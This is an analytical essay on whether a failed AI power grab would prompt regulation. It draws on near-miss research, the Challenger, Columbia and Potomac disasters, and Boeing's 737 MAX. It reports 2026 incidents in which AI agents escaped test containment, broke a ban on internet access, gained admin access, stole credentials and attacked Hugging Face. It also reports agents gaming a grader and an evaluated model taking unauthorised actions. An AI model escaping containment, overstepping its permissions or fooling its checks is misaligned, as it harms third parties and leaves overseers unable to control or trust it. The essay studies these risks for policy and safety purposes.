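People may react badly to near misses, but working out what a good reaction would be takes some arithmetic. Suppose a company's safeguards on its AI systems are equally likely to be strong or weak, and nobody knows which. An attempt by the AI systems to seize power has a 1% chance of success if the safeguards are strong and a 50% chance if they are weak. The overall chance of success is then the average of the two, 25.5%.

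Suppose an AI system attempts a power grab and fails. Strong containment would stop an attempt 99% of the time and weak containment only 50% of the time, so the failure is evidence that containment is strong. The probability that it is strong rises from 50% to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.50), or about 66%. The chance that the next attempt succeeds falls from 25.5% to 17.4%, so people are right to have more faith in the safeguards after the failed attempt.

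But the attempt is also evidence that systems of this kind will try to seize power. Suppose the chance that they would try had seemed to be only 10% beforehand. The overall risk of a successful power grab was then 10% of 25.5%, or about 2.6%. If the chance that such systems will try again is now close to 100%, the overall risk is 17.4%, nearly seven times what it was, even though the failure is reassuring about containment.

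How an attempt fails also matters. Suppose an attempt has a 1% chance of failing narrowly under strong containment and a 40% chance under weak containment. After a narrow failure, containment is about 98% likely to be weak, and the next attempt has a 49% chance of success. A clear failure, in which the system gets nowhere, has a 98% chance under strong containment and a 10% chance under weak containment, so it strongly suggests that containment is strong.

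| What people know | Chance that containment is weak | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that systems try | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt yet | 50% | 25.5% | 10% | 2.6% |
| One failed attempt, details unknown | 34% | 17.4% | near 100% | 17.4% |
| One clear failure | 9% | 5.5% | near 100% | 5.5% |
| One narrow failure | 98% | 49% | near 100% | 49% |

Even a clear failure roughly doubles the overall risk, because it proves that such systems will try. A developer could reasonably object that "near 100%" is too high for the chance that such systems will try, since the system might have been an anomaly produced by one unusual test. But if all anyone knows is that an attempt failed, the overall risk still goes up as long as that chance is now above about 15%.

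How alarmed people should be also depends on what they believed before. Someone who was already certain that these systems would try to seize power learns nothing about motive from the attempt. For that person, the risk falls from 25.5% to 17.4%, and the failure is mildly good news unless the attempt nearly succeeded. People who had thought the idea far-fetched have the most reason for alarm, but they may also be the most likely to explain the event away.

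These figures are illustrative and assume that the next system and its safeguards will be like the last. In practice, the developer would reduce the risk by fixing the fault that the attempt exposed, but would also soon increase it by replacing the model with a more capable one.

The hurricane and flood experiments tested only how people judge containment. People already know that hurricanes happen, so they learn nothing from a miss about whether there will be others. A first failed power grab would give them new evidence that the danger exists. It might therefore alarm them more than the experiments suggest, provided they heard what the system tried to do as well as how it was stopped.

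### When a near miss is good news

Sceptics can fairly say that some near misses show that safeguards work. Sandman explains when they do by comparing a safety expert with an ordinary worker. The expert knows roughly how many near misses of a certain kind occur per accident, so he takes more near misses to mean that an accident is more likely. A worker who doesn't know this ratio can rationally find each near miss reassuring, because it is evidence that such events seldom lead to accidents.

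Suppose, in the example, that AI systems keep trying to seize power and failing, and that nobody knows whether the failures were narrow or clear. After five failures in a row, the overall risk is back to about 2.6%, even if the systems are certain to try again. A company that had stopped dozens of attempts at the first barrier would have good evidence that the barrier was strong, at least against models no more capable than the ones it had stopped.

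Sandman also warns against hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an event was easier to foresee than it was. After a disaster, investigators look for earlier warnings and nearly always find some, but nobody lists similar warnings that were not followed by a disaster. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse looks like an unmistakable warning partly because Three Mile Island followed it.

It is hard to tell whether a safeguard or luck prevented a disaster, because the outcome is the same in both cases. Regulators of American nuclear plants use a better measure, which can count an event as a near miss even if nothing broke. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, they use the term when a fault or error raises the risk of damage to the reactor core enough that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends an inspection team.

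By that measure, the 1979 false alarm at NORAD was partly reassuring, because the officers' checks worked. The Goldsboro bomb was bad news, because only one switch was left to prevent a detonation. The way the attack on Hugging Face ended is not reassuring either, since many of OpenAI's agents stopped because their runs were over, not because a safeguard stopped them.

### Two true accounts of one event

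A company would have considerable freedom in how it described a failed power grab. If a model copied itself to a rented server and an accounts clerk queried the bill two days later, the company could truthfully announce that its staff had found and removed an unauthorised process and that no customer had lost any data. A critic could say, just as truthfully, that the model had been outside the company's control for two days and that every security system had missed it. Readers would probably see resilience in the first account and vulnerability in the second. Neither account includes the model's reason for copying itself, which raises the overall risk in the worked example.

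The company would probably publish first because it would hold the logs, and it would have a strong incentive to emphasise that its staff had caught the problem. But companies don't always choose a reassuring account or stick to it. OpenAI spoke of a warning shot, and Anthropic's second verdict on its own models was harsher than its first.

Sandman advises anyone who wants people to take a near miss as a warning to stress how close the disaster came and how much luck was involved, and to say less about how well everyone coped. Campaigners could do this after a failed power grab if they had the details. He also advises convincing people beforehand that near misses of this kind lead to real accidents often enough to matter. Road-safety campaigners can use crash statistics for this, but nobody can do the same for AI power grabs, because none has succeeded and so there is no ratio of near misses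 to disasters to quote.

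## How organisations get used to warnings

In their experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked people about one lucky escape at a time. An organisation that runs a dangerous technology may have dozens of similar escapes, and its staff use what they concluded from each one to judge the next. Similarly, an AI developer that caught a model trying to seize power would probably have seen milder misbehaviour before, and if nothing bad had come of it, the staff might treat the attempt as equally minor.

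The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The book examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven crew members. Vaughan used "deviance" to mean conduct that outsiders would see as a clear departure from the rules. She told Times Higher Education that people inside the organisation can come to find such conduct normal and acceptable.

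### The O-rings before Challenger

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets had a steel case made of stacked segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem with the booster joint to 1977, when Thiokol filled a booster case with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The joint should have closed more tightly, but it opened by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol didn't think this would cause significant problems, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, disagreed. He wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and in January 1978 he drafted a memo for his branch chief to sign, warning of gas leaks and "catastrophic failure".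 They sent a stronger memo a year later, but the commission found no reply to either.

In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the primary rings, the deepest damage ever found on a primary ring in that type of joint on a recovered booster. Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system, and nobody raised it at NASA's top-level review before the next flight. Thiokol blamed holes in the insulating putty, and NASA later changed the type it used. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that it could not rely on the backup ring once the pressure had built up. It reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle, and the flights continued.

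As more burned rings came back, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. In April 1985 gas got past a primary ring in another joint and burned the backup. Marshall formally restricted further launches and then waived the restriction flight after flight. On the night before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold weather could stiffen the rubber, but they lacked enough data to persuade the managers. The commission concluded that NASA was by then wrongly asking its contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe, rather than that it was safe.

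Each flight went through roughly the same cycle. An inspection found damage that nobody had predicted, and engineers analysed it and judged it tolerable. The next shuttle returned safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis, and engineers then judged the next case against damage of that size. Vaughan adds in *System Effects* that the evidence was easy to discount. When a clean flight followed one with a damaged ring, the problem seemed solved. Unusually bad damage came with unusual conditions that seemed unlikely to recur. Once damage was common, engineers took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as expected.

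NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times before Challenger's last launch. Those successful flights were some evidence that the shuttle was safe, but weaker evidence than NASA thought. A shuttle with a 4% chance of destruction on every flight would still survive 24 flights in a row about 38% of the time (0.96²⁴).

### Recklessness, concealment and accepted risk

In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan writes that the analysis and the shuttle's safe returns had convinced NASA's engineers and managers alike that it was safe to fly. Nobody was playing Russian roulette, she writes, and she found no reckless managers who knew about a danger and went ahead anyway.

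Vaughan also rejects the explanation that somebody hid the problem. People throughout NASA knew that the rings were burning, she argues, but those responsible for oversight could not see how serious it was. The reviews before each launch had four levels, and every level relied on analysis from the project's own engineers. NASA's internal safety staff got their funding and authority from the agency they were checking. She calls this structural secrecy. The presidential commission was harder on individuals. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, the commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and had failed to tell senior officials. The damage that went unreported in 1981 supports the commission on this point.

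The disagreement matters for AI because the two problems need different remedies. A whistleblower can expose a report that a manager has buried, but would find it much harder to blow the whistle on something that all their colleagues have seen and agreed to tolerate.

Accepting a known risk can also be reasonable. The shuttle was an experimental craft that had faults on every mission, and NASA would never have flown it if every fault had stopped the programme. But a reasoned decision needs an explanation of the fault and a limit that doesn't move each time it is exceeded. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the loss of a second shuttle in 2003, found that NASA had tolerated another recurring fault "without sufficient engineering justification". Vaughan notes that NASA always halted flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. It did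 not do so for ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to be surviving, because a full analysis would have delayed the schedule.

### The same mistake in 2003

After the loss of Challenger, NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the booster joint that had failed. President Reagan ended the agency's business of launching private satellites, and the armed forces stopped relying on the shuttle to launch their own.

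The commission had also asked for a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), NASA set up the office without that authority, and each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. The programmes they supervised still funded their work. In the decade before the report, the shuttle programme's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power. NASA also cut its safety staff again, and the new space station needed deliveries on fixed dates. Many people at NASA believed that the changes since Challenger had made it a different agency. The board found that by 2003 the old tolerance of unexpected faults had returned, along with the schedule pressure and the silence of the safety staff.

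This time the fault was in the foam insulating the shuttle's large fuel tank. In May 2003, investigators said that foam had come off one part of the tank, the bipod, on at least seven of the 70 launches that NASA had on film (The Washington Times, 2003). A week earlier, NASA's administrator had known of only four cases. The agency had no film of another 43 launches, which had taken place at night or without working cameras.

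In October 2002 a large piece of bipod foam hit one of the boosters on the shuttle Atlantis. Spaceflight Now reported that managers ordered engineers to look into a redesign but did not formally declare an in-flight anomaly. They kept flying, partly to finish a section of the space station on time. Three months later, foam from the same area struck Columbia's wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the schedule and managers' belief that foam could not hurt the shuttle outweighed engineers' concerns. Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. A few days later the programme's manager held up a piece of foam about the same size, said "We were comfortable with it," and discounted it as a cause.

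The Challenger disaster killed seven people on live television and led to a presidential inquiry, so it created far more pressure for change than a near miss would. Even so, the reforms that followed dealt much better with the faulty seal than with how NASA decided which faults to accept.

### Eighty-five close calls over the Potomac

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, outside Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, then looked for earlier encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport.

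NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) covers 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings between October 2021 and December 2024. On 15,214 occasions, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other with less than 400 feet between them vertically. That count overstates the danger, because controllers at the airport routinely let pilots keep clear of one another by sight, and radar records can't show when they were doing so. But on 85 of those occasions, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

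The helicopter had been following an official route that ran along the river and crossed the approach to one of the airport's shorter runways. A helicopter flying over the east bank at the maximum permitted height of 200 feet would have passed only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glide path. The Air Current reported after the crash that a helicopter and a regional jet had narrowly avoided colliding in the same place in May 2013.

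After that near miss, controllers in the airport's tower formed a working group on helicopters and proposed moving the route or closing that section of it. Managers higher up in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not adopt the proposal, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. The group then asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter charts. The FAA refused because it used that term only for places where aircraft might collide on the ground.

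The FAA held most of the data but did not routinely count the close encounters. Its software flagged 874 encounters near the airport as risky between June 2022 and May 2025, but the reviewers looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule, and classed none of them as a near collision. The Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety, and its near-miss system held no reports from the area. PSA, the airline that operated the jet, could not see the FAA's radar counts. Most helicopter operators did not know they had been setting off collision alarms in airliners, and one that found out changed its procedures.

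Pilots had also been sending reports to NASA's confidential system. The NTSB found 33 about close calls with helicopters near the airport, going back to 1988. In an April 2024 report, an airline pilot asked for better separation from helicopters on the river. Even after the crash, investigators struggled to work out how many close encounters there had been. The first estimates conflicted, so the NTSB set up a group to establish who had which data (Price, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*).

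In its final report, the NTSB blamed the FAA for putting the route so close to a runway approach, failing to review it, and not acting on recommendations. It also blamed the air traffic system for relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other, which had led controllers and helicopter crews to "drift" into more dangerous practices. Controllers were under pressure to handle more traffic than was comfortable, and called their way of coping "make it work". The crew and the tower also made mistakes that night. The helicopter was above its permitted height, its instructor had probably picked out the wrong aircraft, and one controller was doing two jobs.

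The FAA restricted helicopter flights around the airport immediately after the crash and took that section of the route off its charts six weeks later. Nearly 12 years had passed since the near miss that led the controllers to ask for a change.

### Picking out the warnings afterwards

Vaughan concedes part of the best objection to her account, which is that it reflects the hindsight bias Sandman warns about. She writes that the shuttle had unexpected faults on every mission, so burned rings and loose foam did not stand out at the time as they do now. She also says that the loss of Columbia makes it hard to see any mistakes that the reforms after Challenger prevented.

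Figures from the Washington collision offer some support for the objection. When two aircraft get dangerously close, a cockpit system can instruct the pilots to climb or descend. It did so on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights near Reagan National, compared with a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of the 257 that the FAA tracked. A safety official using that ranking to decide where to look for trouble would have had little reason to start there. But the ranking had a serious flaw, because the system does not give these instructions close to the ground, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The figures would have been useful only if someone had noticed this gap before the crash.

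The cases are also a biased sample. Researchers study organisations that tolerated a fault and then had a disaster, but seldom those that tolerated one for decades and turned out to be right. Challenger, Columbia and the Potomac collision therefore can't show how often normalisation of deviance ends badly.

Still, some of the warnings don't depend on hindsight. Ray asked for a new joint in 1977, and the tower's controllers asked for a different route after 2013. Both had identified the danger and proposed a remedy, and neither got a proper answer. It would help to know how often staff at NASA and the FAA wrote equally confident memos about dangers that never materialised.

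### Are AI developers getting used to misbehaviour?

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people in general are already getting used to warnings about AI. They recall that around 2010, people sometimes said the world would surely take notice if an AI was caught lying to its creators or trying to escape. Models have since done both in tests, and the response has been "a collective shrug". They expect each new attempt to be only slightly more serious than the last, and so to seem like old news. They also think developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence, even to themselves.

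Yudkowsky and Soares were writing in August 2025, and the break-ins of 2026 drew much more than a shrug. Misbehaviour in a test is also not necessarily a departure from a safety limit, since testers often try to provoke it. Such a test is more like Thiokol's 1977 water test than a burned O-ring from a real flight. But the water test revealed the flaw that later destroyed Challenger, so its artificial conditions were a poor reason to dismiss it.

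The two authors contrast AI with aviation, where every airliner crash leads to an exhaustive investigation. The Potomac collision makes aviation look like a weaker example, because the exhaustive investigation came only after 67 people had died, even though much of the data had been available for years.

OpenAI's outage in early July 2026 resembles one round of NASA's cycle, because testing resumed after a partial fix. But the managers in charge had missed that agents were reaching the internet. They had not decided to tolerate it, so the case is closer to structural secrecy than to normalisation.

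Anthropic's conduct is better evidence against the pattern, since it judged its own models more harshly when it looked again. A company growing used to misbehaviour would be more likely to judge them more leniently. That evidence has limits too, because NASA also gave the booster joint a more serious classification in 1982 and then flew with it for another three years.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued in August 2024 that a developer might keep using a model even after catching it trying to escape. By then the company might depend on the model for much of its research, and its rivals might be only months behind. A single attempt could also have an innocent explanation, such as that the model was playing a role, and executives who did not want to stop could be hard to persuade. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* treats it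 as a serious possibility that developers will knowingly deploy models that are scheming against them, but adds that these developers might at least devote a much larger share of their resources to the problem.

A developer that continued after a first escape attempt would know it was taking a risk, so this would not yet be normalisation of deviance. With strong enough safeguards, the decision might even be defensible. Normalisation could begin with the second attempt, when staff could point out that they had continued after the first and nothing bad had happened.

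Redwood Research also makes a more hopeful case in *Catching AIs red-handed*, which considers it plausible that developers would adopt a policy of no longer using any model they caught trying to escape. NASA's record gives this some support, because the agency did stop flying when a threat was unmistakable. A developer might likewise shut down a model whose logs clearly showed a plan to escape, but it would find it easier to tolerate an attempt that could pass for a bug or over-eagerness. If the developer had published its policy beforehand, outsiders could at least tell when it relaxed that policy.

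## Who gets blamed

The third step of the hopeful argument requires people to blame AI development for a failed power grab. Even if they agreed that the event was dangerous, they might instead blame a careless engineer, a contractor or one reckless company, and dealing with any of those would be easier than limiting AI itself. The organisation that knew most about the event would also have the most to lose from an honest account of it.

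### Why officials fear blame

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. A minister who closes one town's hospital to pay for better ones in two other towns can expect more anger from the first town than thanks from the others. Politicians therefore try to keep awkward issues off the agenda, find scapegoats, hand decisions to somebody else, or wait to see which side is winning and join it.

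Limits on AI would cost companies, investors and some workers money, and they would know which politicians to blame. Nobody could point to the disaster that the limits had prevented. The theory therefore predicts that politicians will be reluctant to impose them. A failed power grab could weaken that reluctance, because an official who did nothing after the first attempt might be blamed for a second.

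Politicians can escape this bind by writing a trigger into law, so that a painful measure takes effect automatically when an agreed condition is met. Some people propose something similar for AI, with governments deciding in advance what would count as a warning shot. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, cautions that politicians can switch off a trigger as easily as they set it. Swedish and German politicians softened automatic pension cuts as elections approached.

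Christopher Hood, another political scientist, sorts defences against blame into three kinds. Officials can argue that there is no problem or that it is someone else's fault. They can delegate, so that another body is formally responsible. Or they can follow a set procedure and later say they did what the rules required. Delegation and procedure work only if they are in place before trouble starts, so an official caught by surprise has to rely mostly on argument.

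*Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) tested whether officials under attack retreat in stages, first denying the problem, then admitting it but denying responsibility, and finally accepting both. The study used about 100 days of newspaper coverage of each of two British exam fiascos, in Scotland in 2000 and in England in 2002. Ministers took two to three weeks to admit the problem and accept responsibility. The pattern fitted only loosely, because officials did more than deny the problem at first, and resignations led to new rounds of blame. The results also cast doubt on the common belief that ministers set up inquiries to bury a problem, so an inquiry after a failed power grab would not necessarily be a delaying tactic.

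### Telling an excuse from a cause

People shift blame when they offer an explanation because it protects them. The explanation may still be true, so blame-shifting is hard to tell apart from honest explanation. Boerbaitz points out in *Book Review — The Blame Game* that Hood's theory depends on motives that are very hard to prove. An agency that hands decisions to an outside board, for example, may want better decisions, less blame, or both.

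An observer can test an explanation without guessing at the motives behind it. If a company blames a contractor, for example, the observer can check whether firms that never used that contractor had the same failure. The observer can also check whether the organisation acts on its own explanation. A manufacturer that publicly blames its customers while privately redesigning the product probably thinks the product is part of the problem. This isn't conclusive, because careful manufacturers also improve products that are already safe, but a manufacturer with nothing to hide would normally mention the redesign.

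### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 26 October 2018, warnings about speed and altitude began to appear on the captain's display in a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air, an Indonesian airline. Two days later, engineers in Bali replaced the sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The new sensor's readings were off by 21 degrees, and the check after installation did not detect the error.

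On the flight to Jakarta later that day, the captain's controls shook to warn of a stall, and software called MCAS kept pushing the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS to the MAX to improve its handling when the nose was high, and one faulty sensor could set it off. The crew cut power to the motor MCAS was using and continued to Jakarta. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that the crew then reported some of the faults but not the shaking controls or what they had done to stop the software. Because of this omission, PBS reported, maintenance crews did not investigate the problem.

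A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning and had the same trouble. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The near miss on the flight from Bali soon became a reason to doubt the pilots who died on the next flight. A retired American investigator quoted by Fortune (2018) asked why one crew had coped when the next could not, and why Lion Air had not repaired the aircraft. Both questions were reasonable, but few people knew that a third pilot had been riding in the first crew's cockpit and had helped them. Investigators confirmed this only in March 2019, according to *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight* (Swaragita, 2019).

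Neither crew had read about MCAS in the aircraft's manuals. The legal blog Cooley PubCo (2022) quotes a message in which Boeing reminded the FAA to delete references to MCAS, saying it operated "way outside the normal operating envelope".

Lion Air and Boeing both defended themselves. In their preliminary report, investigators said the aircraft had not been airworthy on the flight from Bali. Lion Air's president director answered that engineers had checked it and cleared it to fly "according to procedure", The Jakarta Post (2018) reported. Boeing issued a press release that selectively highlighted evidence of pilot error and poor maintenance from the same report. According to the American financial regulator, the SEC (2022), an internal review at Boeing had already concluded that MCAS was a continuing safety issue, and Boeing had begun to redesign it. The press release mentioned neither the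 review's conclusion nor the redesign. Boeing later agreed to pay a penalty of $200 million, and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed to pay $1 million, both without admitting or denying the regulator's findings.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond to the fault. The MAX kept flying, and Boeing kept raising production. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators then grounded every MAX in the world. About six weeks later, Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that nothing had slipped through certification, the process by which the FAA approves an aircraft's design, and that Boeing had followed its usual steps.

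The competing explanations led to very different remedies:

| Explanation | Remedy | Could the MAX keep flying? |
|---|---|---|
| The pilots responded badly | More training, clearer checklists | Yes |
| Lion Air failed to repair the aircraft | Better maintenance and fault reports | Yes, apart from that aircraft |
| Boeing designed MCAS badly | New software, new manuals | Not until Boeing had fixed it |
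| The FAA approved a bad design | New rules and stricter oversight | No, and other designs might need checking |

Boeing had emphasised the first two explanations, which would cost it the least, and both had some basis. KNKT's investigators listed nine contributing factors, which Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarises as a chain that Boeing set off but that would not have ended in disaster without the other factors. Lion Air should have grounded the jet, and 31 pages were missing from its October maintenance logs, according to South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*. But KNKT also judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate.

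The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) puts most of the blame on Boeing, for assuming that pilots would respond faster than they did, and on the FAA, for weak oversight. The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing's own employees, and in a 2016 survey 39% of those employees said they had felt undue pressure. Both organisations suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that if an aircraft could comply and still crash twice in five months, the regulations were at fault. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The two parties still worked together on a bill to tighten certification.

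Boeing's early account failed both checks on an explanation. Boeing was redesigning the software while it drew attention to the pilots, and the second crash involved a different airline, crew and maintenance team. But outsiders could not apply either check before March 2019, because the redesign was confidential and the second crash had not yet happened.

Critics of a company can also blame the wrong thing. Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the MAX factory, warned before the first crash that rushed production was putting safety at risk, and wrote to Boeing's board less than three weeks before the second. The committee praised him and thought Boeing should have listened, but found no evidence that the production problems he described had contributed to either crash.

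### Three explanations of the 2026 break-ins

People who blame the AI agents for the 2026 break-ins usually call them misaligned or rogue. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the attack on Hugging Face an early example of an AI system going rogue, because the agents got into another company's network without any human's knowledge or approval. It adds that the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's computers. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* calls the attack the clearest warning shot so far. One of the outside investigators on the METR report wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might also be the last warning shot.

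If the agents' behaviour was the main problem, the natural remedy is to slow development. Developers would hold back more capable models until they could train them to respect limits, or at least contain them reliably.

Others blame OpenAI and object to the word "rogue". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that OpenAI's managers set the agents' goals and limits, and that investigators who start by asking why a model misbehaved may end up helping the company defend itself. A company can more easily say that nobody could have foreseen the harm if everyone already describes the cause as a machine acting on its own.

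Their best evidence is a 64-day timeline they assembled from OpenAI's own disclosures. In addition to the warnings in late May and early July, there was one on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents probing OpenAI's internal network. Researchers traced the activity to the test and to the message board, and staff advised that the test could continue. The July alert also showed that agents had gained administrator access to the service they were using as a message board, yet the work resumed two days later. After confirming that its models were behind the attack, OpenAI took three more days to shut down the research models, and it found a last copy still running on 29 July.

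OpenAI could therefore hardly argue that it had no warning. The June advice also looks more like normalisation of deviance than the July outage did, since staff had seen the message board and judged it tolerable. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, makes the same comparison to Vaughan's study of Challenger. He wants OpenAI's safety team to have the power to refuse a restart, and the company to record its reasons whenever it allows one.

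Nguyen and colleagues favour holding the company liable through ordinary law enforcement, and by the time they wrote, several American authorities had opened inquiries. They also claim there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. That is harder to accept, because OpenAI shut the models down only after the attack was over and had played little part in ending it.

The third explanation is that the tests were badly set up. Anthropic and Meta both pointed to configuration errors, and outside experts criticised OpenAI's arrangements too. One told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have physically cut the test off from the outside world. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes a Georgetown researcher as saying that "the front door was left open" in several cases where the agents reached accounts on other services.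 Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that a network rule can enforce a boundary that a written instruction can only tell a model to stay inside.

The fix that follows from this explanation is better test security, which would be quick and fairly cheap but would not change the models or how fast companies build them. Telling Lion Air to improve its maintenance would likewise have left the design of the Boeing 737 MAX unchanged.

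### Was the danger exaggerated?

Some critics think the affair was much less alarming than the coverage suggested. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, collects some of the wilder reactions. One widely shared post described the agents as a series of civilisations, and a congressman wrote that they had chosen a leader and used "kamikaze agents". Higgins blames journalists and researchers for repeating the industry's claims about how powerful its products are.

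He is right that some of these descriptions went well beyond the evidence, but his own account has problems. He writes that the agents were coordinating as instructed, but OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. In an earlier essay, *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026), he argues that agents in such cases did unexpected things that OpenAI had not restricted. That doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had forbidden the internet access that its team noticed in May.

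Newport makes a more technical objection in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*. Much of the evidence for plotting comes from the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked, and a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its decision. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what the agents wanted, but it also weakens the reassuring claims, including METR's finding that the agents were trying to fool an automated grader rather than people. The evidence of what they did, such as the stolen credentials and the intrusion, doesn't depend on their written reasoning.

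A more cynical version is that AI companies gain from the alarm. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, argues that talk of unprecedented danger creates awe that attracts funding. Hussain (2026), in *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?*, reports a claim that OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerated the scare while arguing for rules that only giant companies could afford. Platformer rejects the idea that the attack was a marketing stunt, noting that OpenAI's models hacked one of the company's own partners, that OpenAI failed to notice for days and that law enforcement became involved. An expert quoted by Live Science says that companies have an incentive to make their models look powerful, so readers should separate the technical evidence from the marketing, but that this incentive doesn't make the findings false.

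If the sceptics persuaded the public, the hopeful argument would fail at its second step, before anyone got as far as assigning blame.

### Choosing between the explanations

The three explanations can all be true. MCAS pushed the nose down, and Boeing was responsible for MCAS. Similarly, OpenAI's agents could have been misaligned, its managers careless, and the test easy to escape. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened if the agents had respected the ban on internet access, managers had stopped the test in June, or the network had had no way out.

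Faulty test settings can't explain every incident, however. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions even in the British test that deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's reassessment of its own cases also supports this, since a configuration error doesn't explain why a model dismissed good evidence that its targets were real.

One careless company was probably not the whole problem, because four developers had break-ins within a few months. All four may have been careless, and two had worked with the same contractor. But if carelessness is that common among the leading developers, the problem is industry-wide, and suing one company would not be enough to correct it.

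The remedies can also be combined. A company that expects to pay for any damage has a reason to secure its tests, and if the damages were large enough, it might also delay a model it couldn't contain. The main disagreement is over whether containment will keep working. Liability and better tests may be enough if ordinary security can contain much more capable models. Otherwise they would only help for a while, and the case for slower development becomes much stronger. The break-ins don't settle this, because nobody had tried good containment on the agents that escaped.

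Politicians who want to avoid blame have the most reason to favor the narrowest explanation. Fixing a test environment imposes no losses on voters or investors, and a developer can announce within weeks that the work is finished. Punishing one company creates one powerful enemy, but its rivals may not mind. Slowing AI development imposes losses on the whole industry and its investors. After a failed power grab, a politician who wants to be seen to act could choose either of the first two responses and truthfully say that it dealt with a real cause.

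The evidence for checking a developer's explanation of a failed power grab would also be uneven. Other developers' incidents would show whether the problem was confined to one company. It would be much harder to learn whether managers privately doubted the explanation, as Boeing's did about MCAS. The terms of METR's investigation of OpenAI did not cover how well the safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated itself. Singh notes that METR also acknowledged that worry about whether developers would invite it back had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its main conclusions. The investigators had more than a thousand transcripts from the agents, but no comparable record of what OpenAI's managers said to one another when they decided to carry on.

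## When industrial accidents and drug scares have produced laws

The fourth step of the hopeful argument is that near misses lead to laws. This has sometimes happened, though politicians can also agree that an event was dangerous and on who was to blame, and still pass no law. In 1962 the United States tightened its drug laws after narrowly avoiding a disaster that had struck Europe. A reactor accident in 1979 and a chemical leak in 1985 also led to rule changes, although neither killed anyone.

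### Problems, proposals and politics

The standard account of how events turn into laws comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that noticing a problem, looking for solutions and choosing among them happen separately and in any order. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the idea to a 1972 theory that described organisations partly as "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

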